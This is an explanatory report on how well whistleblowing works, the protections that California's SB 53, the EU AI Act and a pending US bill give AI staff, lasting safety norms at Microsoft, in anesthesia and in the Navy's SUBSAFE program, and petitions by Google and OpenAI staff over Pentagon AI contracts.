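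*Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. Employees who witnessed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence of it.

People's stated willingness to report wrongdoing is a poor guide to whether they will report it. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to intentions to report than to actual reports. If 80% of an AI company's staff said in a poll that they would report a dangerous release, that would be weak evidence that any of them would do it. The same meta-analysis suggests that the workplace predicts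 retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal traits do, so a company can probably reduce retaliation.

### Who exposed the big frauds

The most careful count of successful whistleblowing, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16, and the American financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), exposed ten.

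The study also produced the much-quoted figure that 82% of named employee whistleblowers, or 14 of 17 cases, lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. One executive appears in more than one of those cases. Two of the people counted don't look like typical victims of retaliation. One was a vice president who received a prison sentence, and the other was a chief executive who resigned soon after forcing the company to disclose its problems and was running another company within a year. Others plainly suffered, including Jim Alderson, who lived in five towns in the ten years after he exposed a hospital company. The case closest to a safety dispute is that of George Galatis, an engineer at the nuclear plant operator Northeast Utilities. His co-workers shunned him, and he later said he wouldn't blow the whistle again.

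The 82% and the survey's 22% could both be roughly right. The survey covers any wrongdoing a worker saw, while each of these frauds was large enough to lead to a serious shareholder lawsuit. An engineer's own risk probably depends on how much the report could cost the company and whether it goes outside the company. In another ten fraud cases, the employees stayed anonymous.

Dyck and colleagues could also compare legal protection with financial rewards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud and required a confidential channel for reports about accounting. The older False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the US government 15–30% of what it recovers. Such fraud is especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills.

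| Frauds that came to light | Exposed by employees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Sarbanes-Oxley | 21 of 114 | 18% |
| After Sarbanes-Oxley | 5 of 38 | 13% |
| In healthcare | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| In other industries | 19 of 135 | 14% |

There is no sign that protection made employees speak up, but five cases are too few to show that it made them quieter. Rewards seem to have done more, although the evidence is only seven cases. Two of the rewards were $35 million each and a third was $70 million. Sums that large would make up for a lost career, which a right to one's old job does not.

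Rewards may also draw people away from internal channels. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only half of those who sued under the False Claims Act had first reported inside the company. But those who went straight to the government tended to work at companies with weaker governance, which were less likely to investigate a report and more likely to retaliate, so their choice may have been sensible.

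The possibility of a report can also deter fraud even when nobody makes one. According to Chicago Booth, research by Lee suggests that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC's reward program had a similar effect.

### Does the wrongdoing stop?

Dyck and colleagues began with frauds that had come to light, so their count leaves out every employee who reported a fraud without result. *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (Near, 1995) defined whistleblowing as effective if it gets the wrongdoing stopped, and called research on what makes that happen "woefully absent".

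Thirty years later there was still little research on what follows a report. For *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) searched 1,077 papers and found only 34 that addressed the subject and met their standards. The count is low partly because they excluded 656 papers whose journals weren't on an Australian quality list. The larger problem is that 31 of the 34 studies covered only the whistleblower's side. Whistleblowers can describe what happened to them, but they are badly placed to judge whether they were right, and those forced out may never learn whether the company changed.

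Heese and colleagues found that 30% of False Claims Act cases end in a settlement, which is the closest figure to a success rate. It is an imperfect measure because some of the allegations in the other cases were presumably false, and a company can pay a settlement without changing how it works.

The evidence is better on reports that stay inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. In the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher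 had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

The hotlines may not be the only reason for fewer lawsuits, because a well-run company is likely to encourage reports and to avoid lawsuits in other ways. But a company with more problems should have more of both reports and lawsuits, which is the opposite pattern. On average, then, a rise in reports seems to be a good sign, which gives some support to Boeing's claim that it wanted its 2024 surge in reports.

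More than half of the two million reports concerned harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters. About 160,000 (8.1%) were about workplace safety, and only 0.7% were about accounting, even though Congress required the hotlines because of accounting. Most of the safety reports probably concerned hazards to staff, such as a missing guard on a machine, rather than products that might kill their users.

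Miceli and colleagues report that internal whistleblowing is more common where employees know exactly where to go, a particular person has the job of following up, and a strong policy forbids retaliation. An open-door policy doesn't meet these conditions. They also describe how employees stop using a reporting channel. At the elevator company, for example, the vice president might dismiss the first three reports about reruns as griping. The engineers would conclude that reporting is useless and stop, and the vice president would then take their silence to mean that the brake tests were fine. Threats can also backfire. They don't deter many whistleblowers, and they push some to go to the press.

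### From fraud to danger

Researchers study fraud because it leaves records, such as lawsuits, settlements and corrected accounts. Dyck and colleagues could also identify when a fraud was exposed from the share price, which fell by an average of 20% over about two days. Fraud is also illegal and usually under way by the time anyone reports it, whereas a reckless release may be legal and may never cause harm.

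A whistleblower can be right about a risk and still be unable to prove it. Suppose an engineer correctly estimates that a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the company goes ahead, there is a 95% chance that nothing happens and the engineer looks like an alarmist. If the company waits, nobody finds out what would have happened. An accountant who finds a second set of books, by contrast, can show it as evidence of fraud. People are more likely to report when the wrongdoing is serious and the evidence is convincing. Safety warnings often concern serious risks but lack that evidence.

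Rewards for reporting fraud are also poorly suited to safety concerns. A whistleblower who is paid a share of the money recovered gets nothing if the report prevents the loss. More generally, fraud laws don't help someone who isn't alleging a crime, a gap that current and former AI staff complained about in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

Other findings probably carry over. Being ignored by a manager probably discourages engineers at least as much as accountants, and a named person who follows up probably helps at least as much with a test result as with an invoice. The retaliation figures are harder to transfer. A manager who has only made a risky decision has less reason to silence anyone because they aren't facing prison, but colleagues may have less sympathy for a person who disclosed company secrets to stop something legal.

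### Three laws for AI staff

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. Under a provision of the European Union's AI Act that has applied since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of violations of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would create protection across the United States if passed. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

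| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can go outside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | National authorities and EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
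| US bill | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies and Congress |

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests whether a large company's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. On Monday, three days before the release, the safeguards fail in three of 100 attempts. The company's frontier safety policy, its published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, requires this test but sets no maximum failure rate. A vice president looks at the result and accepts the risk, and as far as the engineer can tell, that decision is legal.

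SB 53 covers this engineer, because the engineer's job is to test for such dangers. The danger also falls under the act, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and doesn't have to show that the company is breaking a rule. Courts have had little time to decide whether three failures in 100 would meet that standard.

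The engineer can therefore take the result to a manager, to a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate, or to the attorney general. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent this. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter, though the updates and briefings are unlikely to come by Thursday. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of the act, but the act doesn't let the office block a lawful release.

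The engineer's position would be stronger if the company's policy had set a limit of one failure in 100. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published policies, so exceeding that limit would make the release a violation of the act. A committed minority that gets a numerical limit into the policy gives later whistleblowers a legal argument.

If the company fires the engineer for the report, the engineer can sue. Once the engineer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. The act offers no reward, and it doesn't protect a call to a journalist. It also doesn't cover most of the engineer's colleagues. A programmer on the product team who saw the same result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

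If the same engineer worked in the company's Dublin office, they would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act or was very likely to, because EU law has no general category for legal but dangerous conduct. This test may be easier to meet than it sounds. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A release that is lawful in California could therefore be a breach in Europe. The programmer on the product team, a contractor or someone who had already resigned could also report it.

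The engineer in Dublin could report inside the company or go directly to an authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and has an anonymous reporting tool. The directive also protects someone who goes straight to the press, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the US bill has an equivalent provision. However, authorities normally have three months to give feedback on a report. The European rules would also do little for the engineer in San Francisco, who could message the AI Office as anyone can, but is unlikely to get much help from an Irish court if they lose their job in California.

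The US bill would fill some of the gaps in SB 53. It would protect the programmer and contractors, and it would let them report a danger to Congress even if no law had been broken. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court if the department took too long, and seek reinstatement and double back pay. The company couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

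Even with all three laws in force, the engineer would have less power on Thursday than a worker on an offshore drilling rig, who can halt the job. The engineer can only report the danger, and the release goes ahead unless someone with the authority to stop it reads the report in time and agrees.

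## When has a small group changed safety practice for good?

American anesthesiologists still follow monitoring rules that a few of them wrote in the mid-1980s, and the US Navy has run the same submarine safety program since 1963. Microsoft's security engineers also changed how their company wrote software, but their influence faded as its business moved to the cloud. None of these groups came close to the share of a population needed to change a convention in the naming game. They had expertise to offer after a television program, a lost submarine or computer worms made powerful people want a remedy.

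### Three people and the Windows code

By 2001, Microsoft had given two or three people the job of making Windows more secure by reviewing all its code and reporting bugs that attackers could exploit. Steve Lipner, who took over the team that year, calls this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The team switched to training the developers who wrote the code. One member, Michael Howard, kept getting the same questions, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a book of answers.

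That July, a worm called Code Red copied itself onto more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Another worm, Nimda, followed. In October, Microsoft's .NET group, which made tools for building software, paused development to train everybody and look for security bugs, Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Lipner proposed doing the same for Windows, a far larger product. He took the idea up through his managers and later said that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no".

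In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, and gave him the book. Gates had read it by the following Monday. On January 15, 2002, he sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register reprinted. He told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted.

Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance of success than the earlier two because it came from the top executive. This time the Windows division stopped normal development for February and March. Infosecurity Magazine puts the number of developers at 9,000, while ;login:'s *Musings* (2020) puts it at 7,000. If 9,000 people stopped for both months, Microsoft gave up 1,500 developer-years of normal work.

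The original team had about one person for every 3,000 of those developers, so its size can't explain its success. The worms gave executives a reason to act, and Gates had the authority to stop work. Another executive, Craig Mundie, was already planning a company-wide initiative, so Microsoft would probably have announced something without Howard and Lipner. Their influence is clearest in what developers did during the halt, since the developers had the training material and a smaller trial to copy.

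### A review before every release

A two-month halt can't keep software secure for years. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes. The engineers therefore wrote a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and took it to Microsoft's leaders in 2004. Lipner remembers Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, saying that they would do it and not discuss it anymore. The SDL took effect on July 1, 2004, and became mandatory for most of the company's software.

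Lipner (2010) wrote in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that winning the executives' support was "surprisingly easy in retrospect". The executives knew what an attack could do, and the earlier halts had shown that the security team could deliver improvements.

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out what each product team had to do.

| Stage | Main security work |
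| --- | --- |
| Requirements | Get an adviser from the central security team and set security goals |
| Design | Work out what attackers might want and how they could reach it (threat modeling), and switch off features that most users don't need |
| Coding | Follow coding rules, scan the code with automatic tools, and feed the program malformed data to see if it breaks (fuzzing) |
| Testing | Review the code again, including old code carried over from earlier versions |
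| Release | Undergo a Final Security Review by the central team |
| After release | Repair reported flaws and look for their causes |

The Final Security Review takes place two to six months before the software is finished. The product team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. Reviewers from outside the team recheck bugs that it first labeled as security problems and later dismissed, and they test whether the software can withstand attacks recently found to work on similar products. For a major release, they also try to break into the software.

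If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to fix them and also go back to the stage that should have caught them.

Whether the reviewers had stop authority is less clear. Software covered by the SDL couldn't ship without a review, but Lipner and Howard write that the review gives the product team and top managers a picture of how well the software will withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. The security engineers were therefore sure to be heard before each release, but this account doesn't show that they could block one against the managers' wishes.

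### Did the software get safer?

Most of the available comparisons show a drop in flaws of half or more.

| Measure | Earlier product | Later product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security bulletins in the first year | Windows 2000: 62 | Windows Server 2003: 24 |
| Vulnerabilities in the first year | Windows XP: 129 | Windows Vista: 66 |
| Days with security updates in the first year | Windows XP: 26 | Windows Vista: 9 |
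| Bugs found by fuzzing | Office 2003: almost 100 | Office 2010: 7 |

The bulletin counts come from *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), the vulnerability counts from Computerworld, and the update days from Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*. Microsoft produced all three sets of figures. They also depend on how hard outsiders looked for flaws, and attackers had less reason to study Vista because businesses were slow to adopt it. Part of the drop in update days came from a switch to monthly updates. The share of known flaws still unfixed after a year was similar for XP (42%) and Vista (45%).

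The Office comparison is more convincing because an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, tested each version the same way. The security analysts interviewed by Computerworld also doubted the value of bug counts but agreed that Vista was an improvement. *Musings* says the 2002 halt "didn't work" because users still had to install patches all the time. But it concedes that the worms slowed down, and a product with half as many flaws still needs patches.

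By the standard of the five levels, the security engineers changed practice under pressure. Microsoft accepted a long delay to its most important product and then kept the new process for years.

### How the norm faded

In 2014, Microsoft cut jobs in its Trustworthy Computing group and put the security and privacy teams in separate parts of the company (Lemos, *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, 2014). Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that he had designed the changes himself. He argued that a process built for boxed products with a three-year schedule wasn't enough for cloud services, which change constantly. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) remained a company-wide requirement.

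Charney had a point about the schedule, but incentives had also changed. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive that year, had staked the company's future on catching up with Amazon in cloud computing. Former employees told ProPublica that pay and promotion depended on new features. They also said the Microsoft Security Response Center, which had once considered itself the "conscience of the company", was overloaded and had lost influence. One former member said colleagues learned to look for ways to label a report "won't fix".

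Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, went to that center with a weakness he had found in a login product used by millions of people. An intruder who had broken into a customer's servers could use it to forge logins to the customer's cloud accounts and leave hardly any trace. The center declined to act because the intruder would first need to get into those servers. Harris then proposed telling customers to switch off a convenient single-login feature. According to Harris, a product manager replied that this could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract, and called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

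Harris, who now works for a competitor, left Microsoft in August 2020. Within months, it emerged that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack on US government agencies. The product manager didn't respond to ProPublica. Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings but said its assessment of the issue had matched the industry consensus.

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. They used a stolen key that Microsoft had used to sign login credentials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, the company put keeping the service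 running ahead of keeping it secure. It stopped replacing such keys by hand and hadn't finished a system to replace them automatically.

The Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". Other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack, so running a cloud service doesn't by itself explain Microsoft's failure.

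The SDL doesn't seem to have been the main failure. It governs how developers write software, while the old key was a problem of running a live service. However, a coding flaw also let a key meant for consumer accounts open government ones, and checks before release are supposed to catch errors like that. The written rule remained, but people stopped expecting security to take priority over growth.

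Nadella's response resembled Gates's. After the Board's report, he told all employees in *Prioritizing security above all else* to "Do security" if they faced a tradeoff with another priority. Microsoft also tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals, which addressed the incentives former employees had described.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login protected 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations by July 2026. The company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. These are real changes in resources and technical defaults, but Microsoft is assessing its own work, and the figures don't show whether it has delayed a profitable product for the sake of security. The Board can't check Microsoft's progress because the US government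 dismissed its members in January 2025. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through Microsoft's SharePoint software after an earlier patch had failed to fully fix the flaw.

### Studying mistakes that hurt nobody

Deaths from anesthesia were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from them, so Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied near misses as well. He and three colleagues asked anesthesiologists to describe mistakes or equipment failures that had harmed a patient, or could have if nobody had caught them in time. They published the results in 1978 as *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps*.

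The researchers collected 359 preventable incidents in 47 interviews. Human error was involved in 82% and outright equipment failure in 14%. Common problems included a breathing tube coming loose from the machine and someone picking up the wrong syringe. Because the study included mistakes that ended well, it avoided much of the bias that makes famous accidents a poor guide to everyday risk.

The study didn't change practice on its own. Pressure came in April 1982, when ABC's *20/20* said that 6,000 Americans a year would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia. Ellison Pierce, who had collected reports of anesthesia accidents since the 1960s, soon became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists and set up a committee on patient safety. In 1985, he, Cooper and others founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which publishes a newsletter and pays for research. The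 society helped fund it, as did makers of anesthesia equipment, who stood to sell more monitors if monitoring improved.

Money also mattered at Harvard. Anesthesiologists were about 3% of the doctors covered by the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for about 12% of its malpractice losses. A small committee that included Cooper wrote minimum monitoring standards for the nine hospitals, which adopted them in 1985. John Eichhorn and colleagues published the standards in 1986 as *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*.

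The standards required an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. An alarm had to sound if the breathing tube came loose. Some doctors feared that written standards would help patients' lawyers, but the national society adopted similar ones within months of publication. It later added pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger.

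This change reached the highest level, since continuous monitoring is still routine four decades later among anesthesiologists who never met the campaigners. The practice was also easier to keep than many safety norms, because watching a monitor doesn't delay the operation and it protects the anesthesiologist from lawsuits. The interns in Kellogg's hospitals, by contrast, had to hand unfinished work to someone more senior. Regulators and insurers gave anesthesiologists further reasons to comply, so we can't know how long the norm would have lasted on persuasion alone.

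### How much did the monitors help?

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, made anesthesia the best-known success in patient safety. According to the report, deaths fell from about two per 10,000 anesthetics in the early 1980s to one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the time it was written, at least a 40-fold drop.

Robert Lagasse disputed this in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002). He found about one anesthesia-related death per 13,000 anesthetics at two hospital networks in the 1990s. Much of the gap between estimates arises because some studies cover every patient and include deaths to which anesthesia contributed, while others cover only healthy patients and deaths with no other cause.

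Harvard's own record shows how much this matters. Eichhorn reviewed about a million anesthetics given to relatively healthy patients between 1976 and 1988.

| Period | Anesthetics | Serious accidents caused only by anesthesia | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the standards | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| After the standards | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

Even before the standards, this group had only one such death per 151,000 anesthetics. Comparing that figure with a rate for all patients would make safety seem to have improved enormously when nothing had changed.

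The accident rate at Harvard fell from one in 75,700 to one in 244,000, but these rates are based on very few accidents. Even if the standards had made no difference, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing at most one accident in the later period.

In a Danish trial published in 1993, Jakob Møller and colleagues assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without pulse oximetry. Staff with the device detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but overall complications and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial was too small to show whether oximetry prevents deaths, because at one anesthesia death per 10,000 patients, each group would have had about one.

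*Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney et al., 2006) found that the share of anesthesia insurance claims involving death or brain damage fell from 1975 to 2000. But the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. Safer drugs, better machines and better training probably contributed.

Malpractice premiums also fell. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anesthesiologists paid an average of less than $21,000 a year, and that some paid less than they had 20 years earlier, adjusted for inflation. An obstetrician might pay ten times as much, so a general fall in premiums can't explain the difference. The monitoring rules probably prevented some deaths, but the evidence that Cooper, Pierce and their allies changed what anesthesiologists do is much stronger than any estimate of the lives they saved.

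### Proof before a submarine dives

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, began with an order from senior leadership after the USS Thresher sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew then couldn't get the submarine back to the surface.

The Navy had received a warning about such joints. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that Thresher had about 3,000 of them exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 with a new ultrasonic method, stopping short of any testing that would delay the ship, and 14% were below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

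The Navy created SUBSAFE that December. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and allow the submarine to surface after flooding. Each part needs a record, such as a test result or a material certificate, showing that it meets the requirements. A missing record counts against the part even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. By contrast, Thiokol's Robert Lund felt the night before Challenger's launch that he had to prove the launch was unsafe.

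The program also divides power, as Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The program manager controls the budget and schedule, but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority accepts. A safety and quality office checks compliance independently. A submarine without certification can't operate normally underwater, so a few engineers can keep one in port without persuading the shipyard's thousands of workers.

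By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect, because early submarines were primitive and SUBSAFE doesn't address every way to lose one. But no certified submarine has sunk in more than 60 years. In 2005, USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

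SUBSAFE has lasted, but it has needed continued work. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 to check whether discipline had slipped, and set up the independent safety and quality office in 1985. Staff also attend annual training that reminds them of the loss of Thresher. The Navy pays for all this and has no competitor that might launch first, so it can accept a delay more easily than the elevator company could.

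Even a rule this strict doesn't guarantee that everyone shares the norm. For about three decades, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. She pleaded guilty in 2021 and told investigators that the Navy's requirement to run some tests at −100°F was "stupid". The program required a record for every part, but its auditors had accepted false ones.

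### NASA's weaker version

After Columbia's engineers failed to get photographs of the damaged wing, the accident investigators cited SUBSAFE as a model. They recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, which would control the technical requirements, decide all exceptions to them and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Headquarters would fund it directly so that shuttle managers couldn't cut its budget.

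In 2005, NASA's chief engineer began giving individual experts formal warrants to decide technical questions in their fields. Within about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced the warrants with a system run through the engineering departments at NASA's centers. Engineers in those departments still had a separate line for raising objections, but it ended with Griffin, who was also responsible for getting the shuttle flying.

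The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing, and the person who accepted the risk knew about them. This was better than what happened before Challenger, when the senior officials never heard the objection. In a similar dispute in the Navy, however, the program manager would have had to find an option that the technical authority accepted. NASA had changed its written rules and spent money on safety offices, but the head of the agency still made the final decision under pressure.

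The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms made it safer. All 22 flights after the Columbia accident returned safely, but NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, 22 flights would all return safely about two times in three without any improvement.

NASA's 2024 decision about Boeing's Starliner capsule is better evidence of a change in practice. Several of the capsule's thrusters had malfunctioned while it was carrying two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that it could bring them home safely, but NASA's engineers couldn't rule out another failure. The agency sent Starliner back empty, and it landed without trouble. The astronauts stayed on the station for months longer than planned.

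## Have petitions by AI staff changed company policy?

Google's staff pushed the company out of a military contract in 2018, but a similar campaign in 2026 failed to keep it out of a broader one. The written pledge Google made after the first campaign lasted less than seven years. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed a joint statement about slowing AI development. Several of those companies' leaders also signed, so the statement is weak evidence that staff can change their managers' minds.

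### Project Maven

In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find and analyze objects in drone video. About 4,000 Google workers signed an internal petition against the project and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published a set of AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

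The pledge was a safety norm in the sense that it specified what work the company had to refuse at the outset, although many signers would presumably have objected to Maven even if the software had worked perfectly. The campaign won a written rule and a change in practice that lost the company money. It probably deserves most of the credit for both, since Google had taken the contract willingly and gave it up only after the protest.

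The staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir took over Maven, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has since used Maven to select targets in the conflict with Iran, with support from Anthropic's Claude model.

Google then moved back toward military work in steps. In December 2022, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025, it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership as a reason. By March 2026, Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work, such as summarizing meeting notes.

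At Microsoft, the written security rules had stayed in force while people stopped expecting security to come first. Google, by contrast, removed its written rule, so the next group of dissenters could not cite a current promise.

### Two letters about the Pentagon

The next dispute began in early 2026 at a competitor, Anthropic, which wanted its Pentagon contract to forbid the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In February, while the two sides were still arguing, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses.

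The signers accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. On this view, the companies didn't know each other's positions, much like employees who each wrongly believe that nobody else objects.

Whether the letter could solve that problem depends on what a company gains by accepting the Pentagon's terms when its rival refuses them. Suppose both refusing is worth 3 to each company. If accepting alone is worth only 2, a company that knows its rival will refuse does best to refuse too. But accepting alone might be worth 4, because the company would also get the work its rival turned down. In that case, knowing that its rival will refuse gives the company a reason to accept.

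The outcome looks more like the second case. Anthropic refused in public, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. OpenAI may not have thought it was crossing the same lines, since it announced three limits of its own, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

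The administration canceled Anthropic's government contracts and labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously given only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, so Google could tolerate the brief without changing its own position.

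In April, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Their argument was partly technical. Classified networks have no connection to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what users ask the model or what they do with the answers. That would make a promise to forbid certain uses hard to keep, because Google couldn't tell whether they were happening.

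Google signed the Pentagon contract on the day it received the letter, which by then had more than 600 signatures. According to The Decoder, the contract states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that the "not intended for" wording has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract.

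### Comparing the shares

The table compares signers with total staff at the time. Google's figures are for its parent, Alphabet, which had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and has nearly 200,000 now.

| Petition | Signers | Share of staff | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, against Maven (2018) | About 4,000 | 4.7% | Let the contract expire and made the weapons pledge |
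| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026) | About 800 | 0.4% | Signed a classified deal in April |
| OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026) | About 100 | 1% | Signed a classified deal, then promised to renegotiate parts |
| Google, against classified work (April 2026) | Just over 600 | 0.3% | Signed the deal the same day |

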